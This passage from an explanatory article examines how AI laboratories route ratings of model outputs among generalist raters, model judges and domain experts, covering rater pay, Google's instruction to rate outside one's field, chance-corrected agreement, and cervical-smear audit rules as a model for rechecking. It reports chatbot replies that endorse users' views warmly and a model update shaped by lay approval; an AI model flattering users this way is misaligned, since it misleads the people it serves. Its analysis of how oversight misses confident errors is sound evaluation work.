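# Routing Oversight Decisions Between Generalist Raters and Domain Experts

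## Who rates model outputs, and what a routing rule decides

AI laboratories need people or programs to judge their models' answers, marking each one as correct or faulty, or as better or worse than another. They use these judgements to block bad answers, to score models before release and to train later versions. Almost any careful reader can judge the answers to most everyday questions, but very few can judge a drug dose or a contract clause, and those few charge a lot and usually have another job.

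Laboratories use a mix of raters. A generalist rater judges outputs without training in the relevant field, and may be a contractor, a crowd worker or an ordinary user who clicks a thumbs-up. A model judge is a language model that rates another model's outputs. A domain expert has professional training and practice in the output's field. The routing rule decides, for each item, whether the cheaper rating from a generalist or model judge stands or an expert rates the output. Passing an item to a more expert rater is called escalation. The two recurring questions are how a laboratory should divide a fixed amount of expert time among far more outputs than its experts can read, and what it loses when it divides that time badly.

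### What each kind of rater costs

Much of the reporting on generalist pay concerns contractors who work on Google's models. Fraizer (2025), in *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union*, reported that GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary with about 1,400 raters on a Google contract, started generalists at $16 an hour. Its "super raters", who usually hold a master's degree or a doctorate, earned $20 or more for the same kind of work. Wired later reported, as quoted in Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise*, that full-time super raters earned $28 to $32 an hour and those who joined later through agencies earned $18 to $22. An advanced degree alone doesn't make a super rater a domain expert, since someone with a doctorate in history is still a generalist when rating an answer about chemotherapy.

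Evidence on time per item is more limited. Particle News' *GlobalLogic Cuts Over 200 AI Raters on Google Projects*, a second-hand summary of Wired's reporting, mentions task timers of about five minutes. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting, says some raters in 2023 had as little as three minutes per answer, for pay that started at $14 an hour.

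The best-known prices for experts come from Mercor, a start-up that recruits professionals to train and grade AI models. Staton, in the Financial Times in 2026, put its average pay at $95 an hour, with radiologists earning up to $375. Angelo (2026), in *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills.’*, gave the company's own average of $86 and found postings that ranged from $10 for bilingual experts to $150 for finance. Much of the work pays far less than these averages. Ngo (2025), in *World’s youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts*, relayed Business Insider reporting that in November 2025 Mercor closed a project that paid thousands of contractors $21 an hour and offered them another at $16.

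The word "expert" in a job advertisement is no more reliable as a guide to a rater's qualifications. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* uses job board data from 4 December 2026, in which the median advertised rate for medicine and nursing was $180 an hour on one platform and $37 on another. For law, the figures were $141 and $20. Some of that gap probably reflects where the platforms hire, but a laboratory that hires "medical raters" could be getting a consultant or a recent graduate.

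How long an expert needs depends heavily on the item. One indication comes from a neighbouring task, the labelling of patient records, in 第一财经's *训练大模型的医生干不动了* (2026). The outlet is the Chinese business news service Yicai, and the title means roughly "The doctors who train large models can't keep going". Zhong Sheng, a medical graduate who labelled records for three years, needed two or three minutes for a new patient and sometimes more than 20 for one with a long history. If expert ratings vary as much, the cost of a single judgement spreads widely:

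| Rater | Hourly pay | Five-minute rating | Twenty-minute rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist, GlobalLogic starting pay (Fraizer) | $16 | $1.33 | $5.33 |
| Expert, Mercor average (Staton) | $95 | $7.92 | $31.67 |
| Radiologist, top Mercor rate (Staton) | $375 | $31.25 | $125.00 |

These costs cover only the rater's time, not the recruiter's margin or a second opinion. A careful twenty-minute reading by an average Mercor expert costs about 24 times as much as a generalist's five minutes, and one by the radiologist costs about 94 times as much.

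A model judge requires computing power and waiting time, not an hourly wage. How much it requires depends on the model's size and how long it reasons. In *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025) therefore use a cost ratio rather than a price per rating. The ratio compares the cost of a "weak" rater, such as a model judge, with that of a "strong" one, such as a human expert.

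Model judges also differ in whose judgement they reproduce. According to Particle News, Wired saw internal documents that pointed to an effort to automate GlobalLogic's rating work with data from its human raters. A judge built that way would tend to miss what those raters miss. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) instead fitted model judges to the labels and written standards of domain experts. On the quality of sources in AI news answers, their judges came much closer to the experts' consensus than frontier models without that preparation. Several of the researchers work for Forum AI, which builds such judges, so they have an interest in the result. Their method still needs expert time, but at the start, when the judge is being built.

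### The routes open to one medical answer

Zhou Yan, another of the doctors in the 第一财经 article, spent two months scoring answers from a large Chinese internet company's health chatbot. The job paid 13,000 yuan a month, and Zhou Yan thought a new medical graduate could have got it with a little preparation. Each morning the team received a spreadsheet of conversations, many beginning with a user's photograph. Raters scored accuracy, language, handling of risk and user experience, with zero as the baseline. If a user sent a picture of a serious injury, an answer that only told them to go to hospital at once scored zero. A positive score also required first-aid steps and some reassurance. Two people scored every conversation and settled on a joint opinion, which the team leader reviewed.

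As Zhou Yan describes it, every conversation took that same path, so nobody had to choose which ones needed more expertise. Most laboratories can't afford three readers per answer, so for them the choice matters. Suppose the chatbot comforts the injured user, gives first aid advice and recommends the hospital, but also advises pulling out a piece of glass lodged deep in the wound, which can make the bleeding worse.

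On the cheapest route, a generalist rater or a model judge reads the reply, finds that it meets every requirement in the scoring guide, and passes it without further review. Goldfarb and colleagues argue that a novice may attend to the tone or length of a medical answer, while a clinician checks whether it gets the urgency right and separates established practice from contested advice. They infer this from research on expertise and did not test it on medical answers. If it holds here, the advice about the glass passes. A missed error is a faulty output that the generalist or model judge passed and nobody escalated.

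A routing rule could instead send the reply to an emergency physician. The trigger might be a low confidence score from the model judge, a disagreement between two generalists, or a standing instruction to send every answer about heavy bleeding to a doctor. Only the standing instruction would reliably catch this reply, because the reply looks good and nobody doubts it.

A reply can also reach an expert by chance. The laboratory accepts the reply, then randomly selects it for an audit sample, a set of items that an expert checks although nobody escalated them. The laboratory needs these checks to estimate how many errors are among the items that passed. Cervical smear laboratories recheck some of their negative slides for the same reason.

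Escalation costs money and can also reduce users' privacy, since sending a medical conversation to an expert means one more person reads it. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported from leaked documents that people read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and that the chats can include sensitive personal information.

### What the rating is for

Whether the missed error about the glass matters, and how much, depends on why the laboratory wanted the rating.

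If a rating decides what happens to a single answer, such as whether a patient sees it, any harm from a wrong rating falls directly on that patient, and accurate ratings of other answers don't offset it. Expert time should go where a mistake is both likely and dangerous.

A laboratory that wants a model's overall score has an easier task, because it can tolerate wrong ratings if it knows their average error. Say a model judge passes 900 of 1,000 medical answers. Physicians check a random 100 of the 1,000 and pass 80, whereas the judge had passed 90. The laboratory can lower its estimate from 90 per cent to about 80, give or take several points for the small sample. It still doesn't know which of the other 900 answers are faulty, but it doesn't need to know that to estimate the overall score.

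Angelopoulos and colleagues refine this kind of correction by sending experts more of the items that the cheap rater is likely to get wrong, while giving every item some chance of selection. If a rule never sends experts the cases where the cheap rater is confident, nobody can measure its confident mistakes, and the overall score stays wrong by an unknown amount. Such a rule might still be sensible for catching individual dangerous answers. When the cheap rater's errors are about as large as the natural spread of the expert's own ratings, the cheap ratings add nothing, and the laboratory does better to spend its whole budget on the expert.

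Training labels are different again, because the model learns from them. Scattered mistakes partly cancel out over many examples, but the model learns a mistake that all the raters share. Lin Jing, a dermatologist with more than 20 years of practice, took part-time work on a skin-diagnosis product and received photographs with no other information about the patient. According to the summary in *训练大模型的医生干不动了* (2026), a republication of the same interviews on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), the company wanted only common diseases as diagnoses, to avoid disputes over rare ones, and the diagnoses converged. Lin Jing concluded that the work made no use of a senior doctor's experience and turned down the offer to continue. The photographs did reach an expert, but the instructions removed most of the reason for using one. A model trained on such labels would have little chance to learn when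 a common-looking rash is something else.

Raters on Zhou Yan's team had an unwritten rule not to give full marks easily, and the team leader sent work back if they gave too many. They looked for faults in good answers, and the chatbot appeared to improve slowly and never quite enough. This habit damages both training labels and overall scores. Comparing the two raters' scores on each conversation would not reveal it, because both raters followed the same rule.

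### Agreement, and the two ways of being wrong

The usual check on a cheap rater is to compare it with an expert on the same items. The agreement rate is the share of items on which two raters give the same judgement. It is easy to compute and often flattering. Take 100 medical answers that a generalist rater and a physician both judge, with the physician's verdict as the reference label, meaning the judgement treated as correct:

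| | Physician: faulty | Physician: sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist: faulty | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Generalist: sound | 6 | 86 | 92 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The generalist and the physician agree on 4 + 86 = 90 of the 100 answers, an agreement rate of 90 per cent, even though the generalist passed six of the ten faulty answers. If "faulty" counts as the positive result, as disease does in a medical test, those six are false negatives, and the four sound answers that the generalist flagged are false positives. A false positive wastes an expert's time or causes a good answer to be discarded. A false negative becomes a missed error unless something else triggers escalation.

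Most of the agreement comes from the fact that most answers are sound. Had both raters handed out the same number of verdicts at random, both would have said "faulty" on 0.08 × 0.10 = 0.8 per cent of answers and "sound" on 0.92 × 0.90 = 82.8 per cent, for a chance agreement of 83.6 per cent. Cohen's kappa, the standard chance-corrected measure, is the agreement achieved beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible:

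κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.836) / (1 − 0.836) ≈ 0.39

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A rater who passed all 100 answers unread would also agree with the physician 90 per cent of the time, but with a kappa of 0. Fraizer reported that GlobalLogic expected its content moderators to maintain 97 per cent accuracy. If only 3 per cent of the material broke the rules, a moderator could hit that target in the same way, by approving everything.

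Kappa also doesn't show how many faulty answers the generalist misses, so those have to be counted separately. If the two raters in the table switch places, so that the physician flags eight answers and the generalist ten, kappa is still 0.39, but the generalist misses four faulty answers instead of six.

Experts don't fully agree with each other either. In a study by Goldfarb and colleagues, experts judging the neutrality of AI news answers reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance in the same way as kappa. A senior expert settled ordinary disputes. Where reasonable experts differed more deeply, a larger group decided, by majority vote if necessary. The resulting reference label is the best available judgement, but a cheap rater who disagrees with it is not always wrong.

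### Expert gain and capacity

Expert gain is the expected reduction in error, weighted by harm, from asking the expert about one item. It is a better basis for escalation than how hard the generalist rater finds the item, because the expert may find it just as hard, or the item may not matter much.

Some invented numbers show the difference. For the answer about the glass, suppose the generalist has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, the physician has a 1 per cent chance, and an error does 100 units of harm. Asking the physician gains 0.04 × 100 = 4 units. For a question about which moisturiser to buy, the generalist might be wrong 30 per cent of the time and a dermatologist 10 per cent, with an error doing 2 units of harm. The gain is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 units, a tenth as much, although the generalist is far less reliable on this question. For a blurred photograph of a rash with no patient history,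 the generalist might be wrong 40 per cent of the time and the dermatologist 38 per cent. Even if an error there does 10 units of harm, the gain is only 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 units. No laboratory knows these probabilities in advance. Machine-learning researchers, who call escalation "deferral", train models to predict where the expert would help.

Capacity, the number of items the experts can judge in a given period, determines how far down the list of gains a laboratory can go. A hundred physician hours a week cover 300 answers at 20 minutes each, including any audit sample. Even the largest pools have less capacity than their headcount might lead one to expect. By Staton's figures, Mercor pays about $2 million a day to some 30,000 experts. At $95 an hour, that comes to roughly 21,000 hours a day across every field it recruits for, or 42 minutes per person.

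A laboratory can appear to raise capacity by giving experts less time per item. Zhong Sheng's employer did this with its record labellers, raising their daily target in steps from 150 patients to 280 and then higher. By the end, even 300 a day did not earn full performance pay. A labeller who handles 300 patients in a ten-hour day has two minutes for each. The simplest records needed about that long, but the long ones needed ten times as much.

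## Google's instruction to rate outside one's field, and what non-experts miss

In December 2024 Google told the GlobalLogic contractors who rated Gemini's answers to stop skipping prompts outside their expertise. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which relays TechCrunch's reporting on internal guidance, quotes both versions of the rule. Under the old one, raters without "critical expertise", for example in coding or mathematics, were supposed to skip the task. The new one read "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge". Raters were instead supposed to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note that they didn't know the field. They could still skip a prompt if much of the information was missing or it contained harmful material that required a consent form.

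One contractor objected that the point of skipping was surely to "increase accuracy by giving it to someone better". Google answered that raters comment on style and format as well as content, and that their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but in aggregate help the company measure how well its systems work. A spokesperson added that the change would not necessarily make Gemini less accurate, because raters would judge only what they understood. The company also pointed to FACTS Grounding, a benchmark it had released that week, which checks whether an answer is accurate according to the material supplied with the question. This is a narrower test than a physician's review, because an answer that accurately repeats an outdated leaflet would pass.

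Under the old rule, raters decided which prompts to skip, and a skip worked as an escalation only if the prompt then reached someone who knew more. If nobody picked it up, the prompt dropped out, and Gemini's score covered only the prompts that raters felt able to judge. The new rule filled that gap with partial ratings. The note that raters added could also have triggered an escalation, but Google did not mention any use for it in its statement.

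Google's reply also made the job sound more superficial than it was. According to Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses outside their area*, the contractors assessed truthfulness, among other things. A rater without medical training can't judge whether an answer about chemotherapy is true.

Raters elsewhere in the industry often get work they aren't prepared for. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Communications Workers of America, a union with an interest in the matter, draws on a survey of 160 US data workers at several companies and 15 interviews. Some 46 per cent of respondents said that several times a week or more they received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. (The report's headline figure of 87 per cent seems to include everyone who didn't answer "never".) More than 60 per cent skipped or escalated tasks at least occasionally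 because they were given too little time. A skip may therefore mean that the rater lacks time rather than knowledge, and a laboratory that sent every skipped item to an expert would use experts' time on some long but easy ones.

### Generalists and super raters

GlobalLogic divided its staff into generalist raters and super raters before the contractor objected. According to the Wired reporting relayed by Outlook Business, generalists had rated Google's search results for years, and the super raters, who included writers, teachers and other professionals, started in 2023, when GlobalLogic took on Google's AI products. In February 2025, Eidelson (2025) reported in *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges* that GlobalLogic managed about 1,800 people who did rating, labelling and training work for Google's AI, including at least one team of super raters.

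The division sorted people by education and background, not by the field of the prompt. The Communications Workers of America report quotes a worker with a doctorate, recruited by a company that wanted specialists in areas of biology, who did the same work as people without doctorates on all but one task. On the Outlier platform, a non-expert marked down a response by another worker, who was an expert in business. Managers there suggested that the worker raise their average with more good work instead of offering a proper appeal. Such a system reverses escalation by letting a less qualified judgement override a more qualified one.

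The Guardian's 2025 investigation found this problem in medical work. Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* retells the account of one rater who was under pressure to work faster on answers about chemotherapy for bladder cancer. She imagined someone with a new diagnosis sitting in a car, searching for the text she was editing. Google repeated that raters provide outside feedback and do not directly affect its models.

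The workforce has changed since then, though the rule apparently has not. HR Grapevine's *'Cut off'* (2025) dates the dismissal of more than 200 contractors on Google's AI products to August 2025. In September 2026, *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers* (Schwartz, 2026) still described Google as having thousands of raters for its search and AI results. It also relayed a 404 Media report that OpenAI's trainers had cheated by using AI. Where that happens, a laboratory receives a model's opinion instead of a person's, so agreement between its generalists and its model judge tells it very little.

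Google does not appear to have publicly withdrawn the 2024 instruction. It has, however, warned customers about model judges, the other kind of cheap rater. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) summarises Google's October 2026 guidance on auditing these judges. The guidance lists a preference for longer answers, too much weight on grammar and formatting, and a tendency to score related models higher. It also warns that they can miss incorrect or unsafe answers.

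### How much a non-expert can look up

A rater who doesn't know a field can still search the web. Rein and colleagues tested how well that works in *GPQA* (2023), a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People who had or were studying for a doctorate in the question's field answered 65 per cent correctly. Highly skilled people from outside the field answered 34 per cent correctly, despite having unrestricted web access and spending more than 30 minutes per question on average. Guessing among the four options would have scored 25 per cent.

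Models have since outscored both groups, so GPQA is mostly of historical interest as a test of AI, but the human results still hold. They overstate the gap on everyday questions, because Rein and colleagues wanted questions that people couldn't answer with a search engine. But many contractors have about five minutes, not thirty. Judging a finished answer also differs from finding one. A well-written explanation can help a reader see that a conclusion follows, but it can also persuade them to accept a wrong one.

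### Dietitians, psychologists and a model judge

*Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model judge could stand in for experts on questions with no single right answer. Its 25 prompts in dietetics and 25 in mental health covered subjects such as food allergies, managing a disease, depression and post-traumatic stress. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo answered each prompt. Ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists then chose the better answer in their own field and explained why. The experts also answered two narrower questions per prompt, such as which answer was more accurate or easier to understand.

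As the model judge, GPT-4 was given the same choices twice, once with an ordinary prompt and once with an expert persona (an instruction to act as a dietitian or clinical psychologist). In a follow-up, ten lay users per field, recruited through the crowdwork site Prolific, picked the better answer overall.

| Agreement on the better answer | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with each other | 75% | 72% |
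| Experts and the plain judge | 64% | 60% |
| Experts and the judge with an expert persona | 68% | 64% |
| Lay users and the plain judge | 80% | 80% |
| Lay users and the judge with an expert persona | 76% | 76% |

The 68 and 64 per cent that the paper's abstract gives for the experts are the figures with the persona. The plain judge's 64 and 60 are the fair comparison with the lay users' 80 per cent. These are weak results, since a coin toss would agree half the time. They are weaker still if the experts and the judge both usually preferred GPT-4o, because chance agreement would then be above 50 per cent.

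The experts' agreement with each other is a realistic ceiling for the judge. The plain judge fell 11 or 12 points short of that ceiling, and the judge with the persona fell 7 or 8 points short. Much of the judge's apparent error is therefore disagreement that also exists among dietitians and psychologists. The same difficulty arises with the medical and professional benchmarks HealthBench and GDPval.

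The persona had a small effect, moving the judge towards the experts and away from the lay users by four points each time. All eight agreement rates between the judge and the people are multiples of 4 per cent, as they would be if each of the 25 prompts counted once. If so, the persona brought the judge into agreement with the experts on one more prompt per field. Szymanski and colleagues report a highly significant difference between lay users and experts (p < 0.0001). Their test must have counted every person's answer separately, since a difference between 20 and 16 prompts out of 25 would be unremarkable.

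On the narrower questions, agreement with psychologists about clarity fell from 70 to 40 per cent with the persona, while agreement with dietitians about accuracy rose from 56 to 67 per cent. Each figure rests on roughly ten questions, so the changes could easily be chance. Still, they don't support the idea that a model becomes an expert when told to be one.

The written explanations are more informative than the percentages. A dietitian objected to an answer that failed to stress the dangers of a ketogenic diet for someone with diabetes. A psychologist called another answer harmful because it told the person what they probably had based on a couple of unspecific symptoms. The model judge often missed such faults. It tended to repeat details from the prompt and the answers, and it treated the more detailed answer as the clearer one. The experts often preferred less detail. One psychologist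 favored a short list of symptoms because a reader with obsessive-compulsive disorder might worry over a long one.

None of this directly shows what lay users miss, because the study compares both groups with the judge and not with each other. In dietetics, lay users disagreed with the plain judge on 20 per cent of choices and experts on 36 per cent. Each choice was between two answers, so lay users and experts disagreed with each other exactly when only one of them disagreed with the judge. That must have happened on between 16 and 56 per cent of choices. Szymanski and colleagues suspect that the judge resembles lay users because its developers trained it on lay preferences, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

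### Dismissive replies that look kind

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) directly compared lay raters with experts, using 200 text conversations in which one side described a personal problem and the other offered support. Three experts, a varying number of crowd workers and three models scored the supporter's messages on 21 components, such as whether the supporter encouraged the other person to say more or turned the conversation to themselves. The components came from four frameworks, three from earlier papers and one new to this paper.

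The scores ran along scales of three to seven points, so the researchers used weighted kappa, which corrects for chance like Cohen's kappa but penalizes small disagreements less than large ones. In the version they chose, the penalty grows with the square of the distance between scores. On a five-point scale, a one-point difference counts a sixteenth as much as a four-point difference.

The median weighted kappa was 0.58 between pairs of experts, 0.60 between the experts' median score and the main model judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 0.33 between the experts and the crowd. Kumar and colleagues give the crowd's range as 0.10 to 0.63 in their results and its median as 0.20 in their discussion, but their table shows a range of 0.12 to 0.70 and supports a median of 0.33. By either median, the crowd agreed with the experts much less than the model did.

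The crowd workers also tended to err in one direction, rating higher than the experts on average on 18 of the 21 components. In one of the four datasets, crowd workers found that the supporter strongly conveyed an understanding of the other person's feelings in half of the conversations, while experts found this in a fifth. In another, Kumar and colleagues looked at the replies that the experts considered dismissive. In 48 per cent of those conversations, at least one crowd worker thought the same reply validated the person's emotions or showed understanding. No two experts disagreed in that way. One such reply said that everybody wishes things were different, which the experts read as brushing the person's trouble aside and one crowd worker read as sympathy.

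Crowd workers in one dataset had an hour of training but were still less reliable than the experts, even on a judgment as simple as whether the supporter asked about the other person's experience. Averaging several crowd ratings, with a median of three per conversation in one dataset, didn't match the experts either. Averaging helps when raters err in different directions, but these raters mostly rated too high.

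However, one dataset provides a serious case for using the crowd. It included the support-seekers' own ratings of how well the replies had made them feel understood. On six of its nine components, the crowd came closer to those ratings than the experts did, with a median weighted kappa of 0.33 against 0.11. Kumar and colleagues warn that the crowd and the support-seekers may both just have rated generously, which would make their ratings look alike. Still, a laboratory that wants to know whether users will feel supported has some reason to ask ordinary people, since the experts were judging whether the reply did what theories of good support call for.

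*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) shows why that second question matters for chatbots. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 replied to each of about 3,000 Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice three times: with no persona, as a close friend and as a therapist. Two model judges scored the replies for comfort, for offering another way to see the situation, and for endorsement, defined as agreeing with the user's account of who is to blame or what someone else intended, or intensifying the emotion. Both personas were more comforting than the default. But the share of replies that stated guesses about other people's motives or the future as fact was 13 percentage points higher for the friend than for the therapist.

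In the human part of the study, 94 US adults rated 90 of the replies, with about three people on each. Two clinically trained raters independently scored 60 of them. These two agreed well on comfort (weighted kappa 0.80) but only weakly on endorsement (0.40), so Chi and colleagues tested the lay raters on the 30 instances of endorsement that both experts had marked. By majority vote, the lay raters caught 18 of the 30, or 60 per cent. With so few instances, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42 to 75 per cent.

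Lay raters caught 86 per cent of the comforting behaviour that both experts saw, but they also reported comfort in 41 per cent of the instances where both experts saw none. They tended to overlook agreement when it was delivered warmly. Overall, on a scale from 0 to 4, they rated the friend's replies 2.87 for helpfulness and the therapist's 2.78, a difference too small to matter.

Endorsement isn't always a fault. Someone whose landlord has cheated them may deserve to hear that the landlord was wrong, and Chi and colleagues did not measure whether any reply did harm. But a laboratory could not use helpfulness ratings to monitor endorsement. A routing rule that escalated only the replies users disliked would send the experts a nearly random selection of the endorsing replies.

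The model judges in this study agreed with the experts' average endorsement score at 0.63 and 0.65, against 0.41 for the lay average. That fits Kumar and colleagues' results but seems to contradict those of Szymanski and colleagues, whose judge sided with lay users. The difference may be that the models were newer or that they had more guidance. Kumar and colleagues gave theirs worked examples, and Chi and colleagues supplied detailed definitions with a sample sentence for each level of the scale, while Szymanski and colleagues mainly asked theirs which answer was better. No experiment here separates the two explanations. Definitions alone don't make lay people rate like experts, since Chi and colleagues' lay raters had an adapted version of the same ones.

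### Faults on the page and faults outside it

Lay raters can find a fault when the prompt and answer contain everything needed to recognise it. They can tell that a reply is rude, rambling, badly formatted or off topic, or that its second paragraph contradicts its first. Some of these faults are serious. An answer that a patient can't follow has failed even if it is correct, and a lay reader may notice this sooner than a specialist who knows the terms.

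Outdated guidance is harder to catch, because nothing in the text shows that it is out of date. An answer might recommend daily low-dose aspirin to a healthy 65-year-old to prevent a first heart attack. Many doctors once gave that advice, but current US guidance is against starting it at that age. A rater who checks the web will find older pages that support the answer.

Omissions are even harder for non-experts to notice, such as a missing contraindication, which is a reason a treatment would be dangerous for a particular patient. Suppose a user mentions taking warfarin, a blood thinner, and asks what to do about back pain. An answer that suggests ibuprofen may describe the drug accurately, give the correct dose and advise taking it with food, but it is still a bad answer because combining the two drugs raises the risk of serious bleeding. A rater must already know about that risk to notice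 that the warning is missing.

The same thing happens outside medicine. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark from a company that sells expert evaluation, describes a client who moved out of her home in August 2024 and asked whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. An AI agent correctly concluded that either date would preserve a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. Every statement a layperson could check was right, but the agent failed to mention that the break would lapse around the end of August 2027, which would matter a great deal if the sale were delayed.

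The studies of emotional support add a third group of faults, which lay raters can see but misread. Everybody could see the remark that we all wish things were different, but the crowd workers lacked the training to recognise what it did, and probably didn't know they lacked it. Almost everyone feels qualified to judge kindness, though few would say the same of chemotherapy. Neither of Google's rules would have helped with such replies, because raters have to realise they can't judge a reply before they can skip it, as the old rule required, or add a note, as the new one does.

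### How partial ratings bias a score

Google defended the ratings as useful in aggregate. That would be true if raters' mistakes cancelled out, but missing a fault can only raise a score.

Let q be the share of answers that are faulty, m the share of those faulty answers that the rater passes, and f the share of sound answers that the rater wrongly fails. The rater's pass rate then differs from the true one by

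measured pass rate − true pass rate = q × m − (1 − q) × f

The first term is the missed errors and the second is the false alarms. The score is right on average only if the two are equal. In the earlier table of 100 medical answers, six missed errors and four false alarms gave a pass rate of 92 per cent when the true rate was 90. Collecting 100,000 such ratings would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be about 92.

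A constant error of two points would not matter much to a laboratory that only wanted to compare one version of a model with the next. The trouble is that m depends on the kind of faults a model makes, and that can change between versions. Take two invented versions of a medical chatbot, each with 1,000 answers. Assume that no answer has both kinds of fault, and that the generalist catches every visible fault and never fails a sound answer:

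| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with a visible fault | 120 | 60 |
| Answers with a fault only an expert would see | 80 | 160 |
| Answers the generalist passes | 880 | 940 |
| Answers that are actually sound | 800 | 780 |

The generalist finds version B six percentage points better when it is actually two points worse, even though the generalist correctly judged everything a layperson could judge. A laboratory that improved its model's style but let its medical knowledge decline would see this pattern, even if it used the ratings only to choose which version to release. Training on lay approval adds a further danger, as the ChatGPT update of April 2025 showed.

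A rater who leaves the difficult part of a rating blank can still inflate the score. Suppose a physician gives an answer five out of five for formatting, five for tone, four for clarity and one for accuracy, an average of 3.75. A generalist who agrees on the first three but declines to score accuracy produces an average of 4.67, because the lowest mark is missing. If the form asks for a single overall score instead, the rater has to guess at the accuracy, mostly from the good formatting and pleasant tone.

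If nobody rated the skipped prompts, the skip rule also biased the score by leaving out specialised questions, where Gemini may well have done worst. Google's change at least got those prompts rated, and it would have been reasonable with a different rating form. Raters could score tone and format on every prompt and mark accuracy as "not judged", and analysts could keep accuracy scores separate from the others. Google would publish no accuracy figure for medical answers until physicians had read a random sample of them. That sample would need to include answers without a rater's note, because raters can only flag the gaps in their knowledge that they notice.

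## Cervical smear laboratories: experts recheck a share of the negatives

US law requires medical laboratories to recheck something close to an audit sample of their cervical smears. For a smear, also called a Pap test, a clinician takes cells from a woman's cervix, and a laboratory examines them on a glass slide for cancer or changes that could lead to it. Most slides are normal, and an abnormal one may contain only a few abnormal cells.

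The rules followed a scandal. In 1987, articles in The Wall Street Journal blamed misdiagnosed cancers on overworked and poorly educated laboratory staff and a lack of quality control, according to *Medicare, Medicaid, and Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) Program* (2009) from CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid. The Los Angeles Times' *Pap Smears* described the case of Loretta Embree, who received normal results for four years from three laboratories before a fourth found an abnormality that needed surgery. Prices encouraged haste, and the Los Angeles Times' *Biomed Firms Race to Improve Pap Smear Tests* reported that some laboratories charged as little as $1 a smear to win orders for more expensive tests. Congress held hearings in 1988 and that year passed a law, reproduced in govinfo's *Certification of laboratories*, that required a daily limit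 on slides per person and criteria for rechecking slides.

### Four rules and their jobs

A US federal regulation, 42 CFR 493.1274, sets out the details. A cytotechnologist, who has completed an accredited training programme in examining cells, normally reads each slide first. The expert is the technical supervisor, described in a job aid from the CDC, the US public health agency, as a physician certified in anatomic pathology. A cytotechnologist is much better prepared than a contractor who rates answers about chemotherapy, so the gap between first reader and expert is narrower here than in most AI work.

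| Rule | Job |
|---|---|
| A technical supervisor confirms every slide read as abnormal or reactive | Escalation |
| A second person reviews at least 10 per cent of the cases read as negative | Audit |
| When a serious lesion appears, the laboratory re-examines the patient's negative slides from the previous five years | Learning from truth that arrives late |
| Nobody examines more than 100 slides in 24 hours | Protection against fatigue |

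A cytotechnologist can finish a case alone only if it seems clearly negative. The physician must look at any cells of "undetermined significance", and even at "reactive" changes, which are usually harmless responses to irritation or infection. For samples from other parts of the body, the regulation requires a technical supervisor to review every one, whether or not the first reader has doubts.

A senior cytotechnologist can do the 10 per cent review instead of a physician if they have at least three years of full-time experience in the past ten, according to another CDC job aid. In many laboratories, therefore, a more experienced colleague checks the reader's work, and the physician sees the slide only if that colleague finds something. The laboratory must finish the review before the patient gets a result, so it can still correct any error it finds.

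Pantanowitz, Hornish and Goulart (2008), in *Informatics applied to cytology*, describe how software typically picks the cases. It marks every tenth negative across the whole laboratory, so readers can't predict which of their slides will be rechecked. It then locks the case so that the first reader can't change the result. A supervisor can raise the share rechecked for a new employee.

### Why checking only the flagged slides is not enough

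Two laboratories might each read 10,000 slides and flag 400, all of which the physician confirms as abnormal, while one misses 10 abnormal slides and the other misses 100. If physicians see only flagged slides, both laboratories' records show 400 flags and no known errors. Statisticians call this verification bias. The first reading determines which items get the definitive check, so the checked items give a distorted picture of the reader's accuracy. Similarly, an AI laboratory that sends physicians only the answers its model judge rates with low confidence will not find the mistakes the judge makes with high confidence.

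The problem can also affect the reference labels used to score an AI system. Holmström, Linder and colleagues (2021), in *Point-of-Care Digital Cytology With Artificial Intelligence for Cervical Cancer Screening*, tested software on smears from a rural clinic in Kenya. For their main comparison, a cytotechnologist screened the digital slides, and a pathologist reviewed the abnormal ones plus a random 10 per cent of the negatives. The other 90 per cent of the negatives were therefore labelled by the cytotechnologist alone. The software flagged 48 slides that had been labelled negative, and the study counted them all as false positives, though some may have contained lesions that the cytotechnologist missed.

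### What a 10 per cent recheck finds

Suppose that 500 of 10,000 slides are abnormal and the first reader catches 400 of them, misses 100 and raises no false alarms. That leaves 9,600 slides read as negative. A second reader rechecks a random 960 of these and, if the second reading is perfect, finds about 10 of the missed slides. Since the sample was a tenth of the negatives, the laboratory multiplies by ten and estimates 100 misses in all. The miss rate is

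missed abnormal slides / all abnormal slides = 100 / (100 + 400) = 20 per cent

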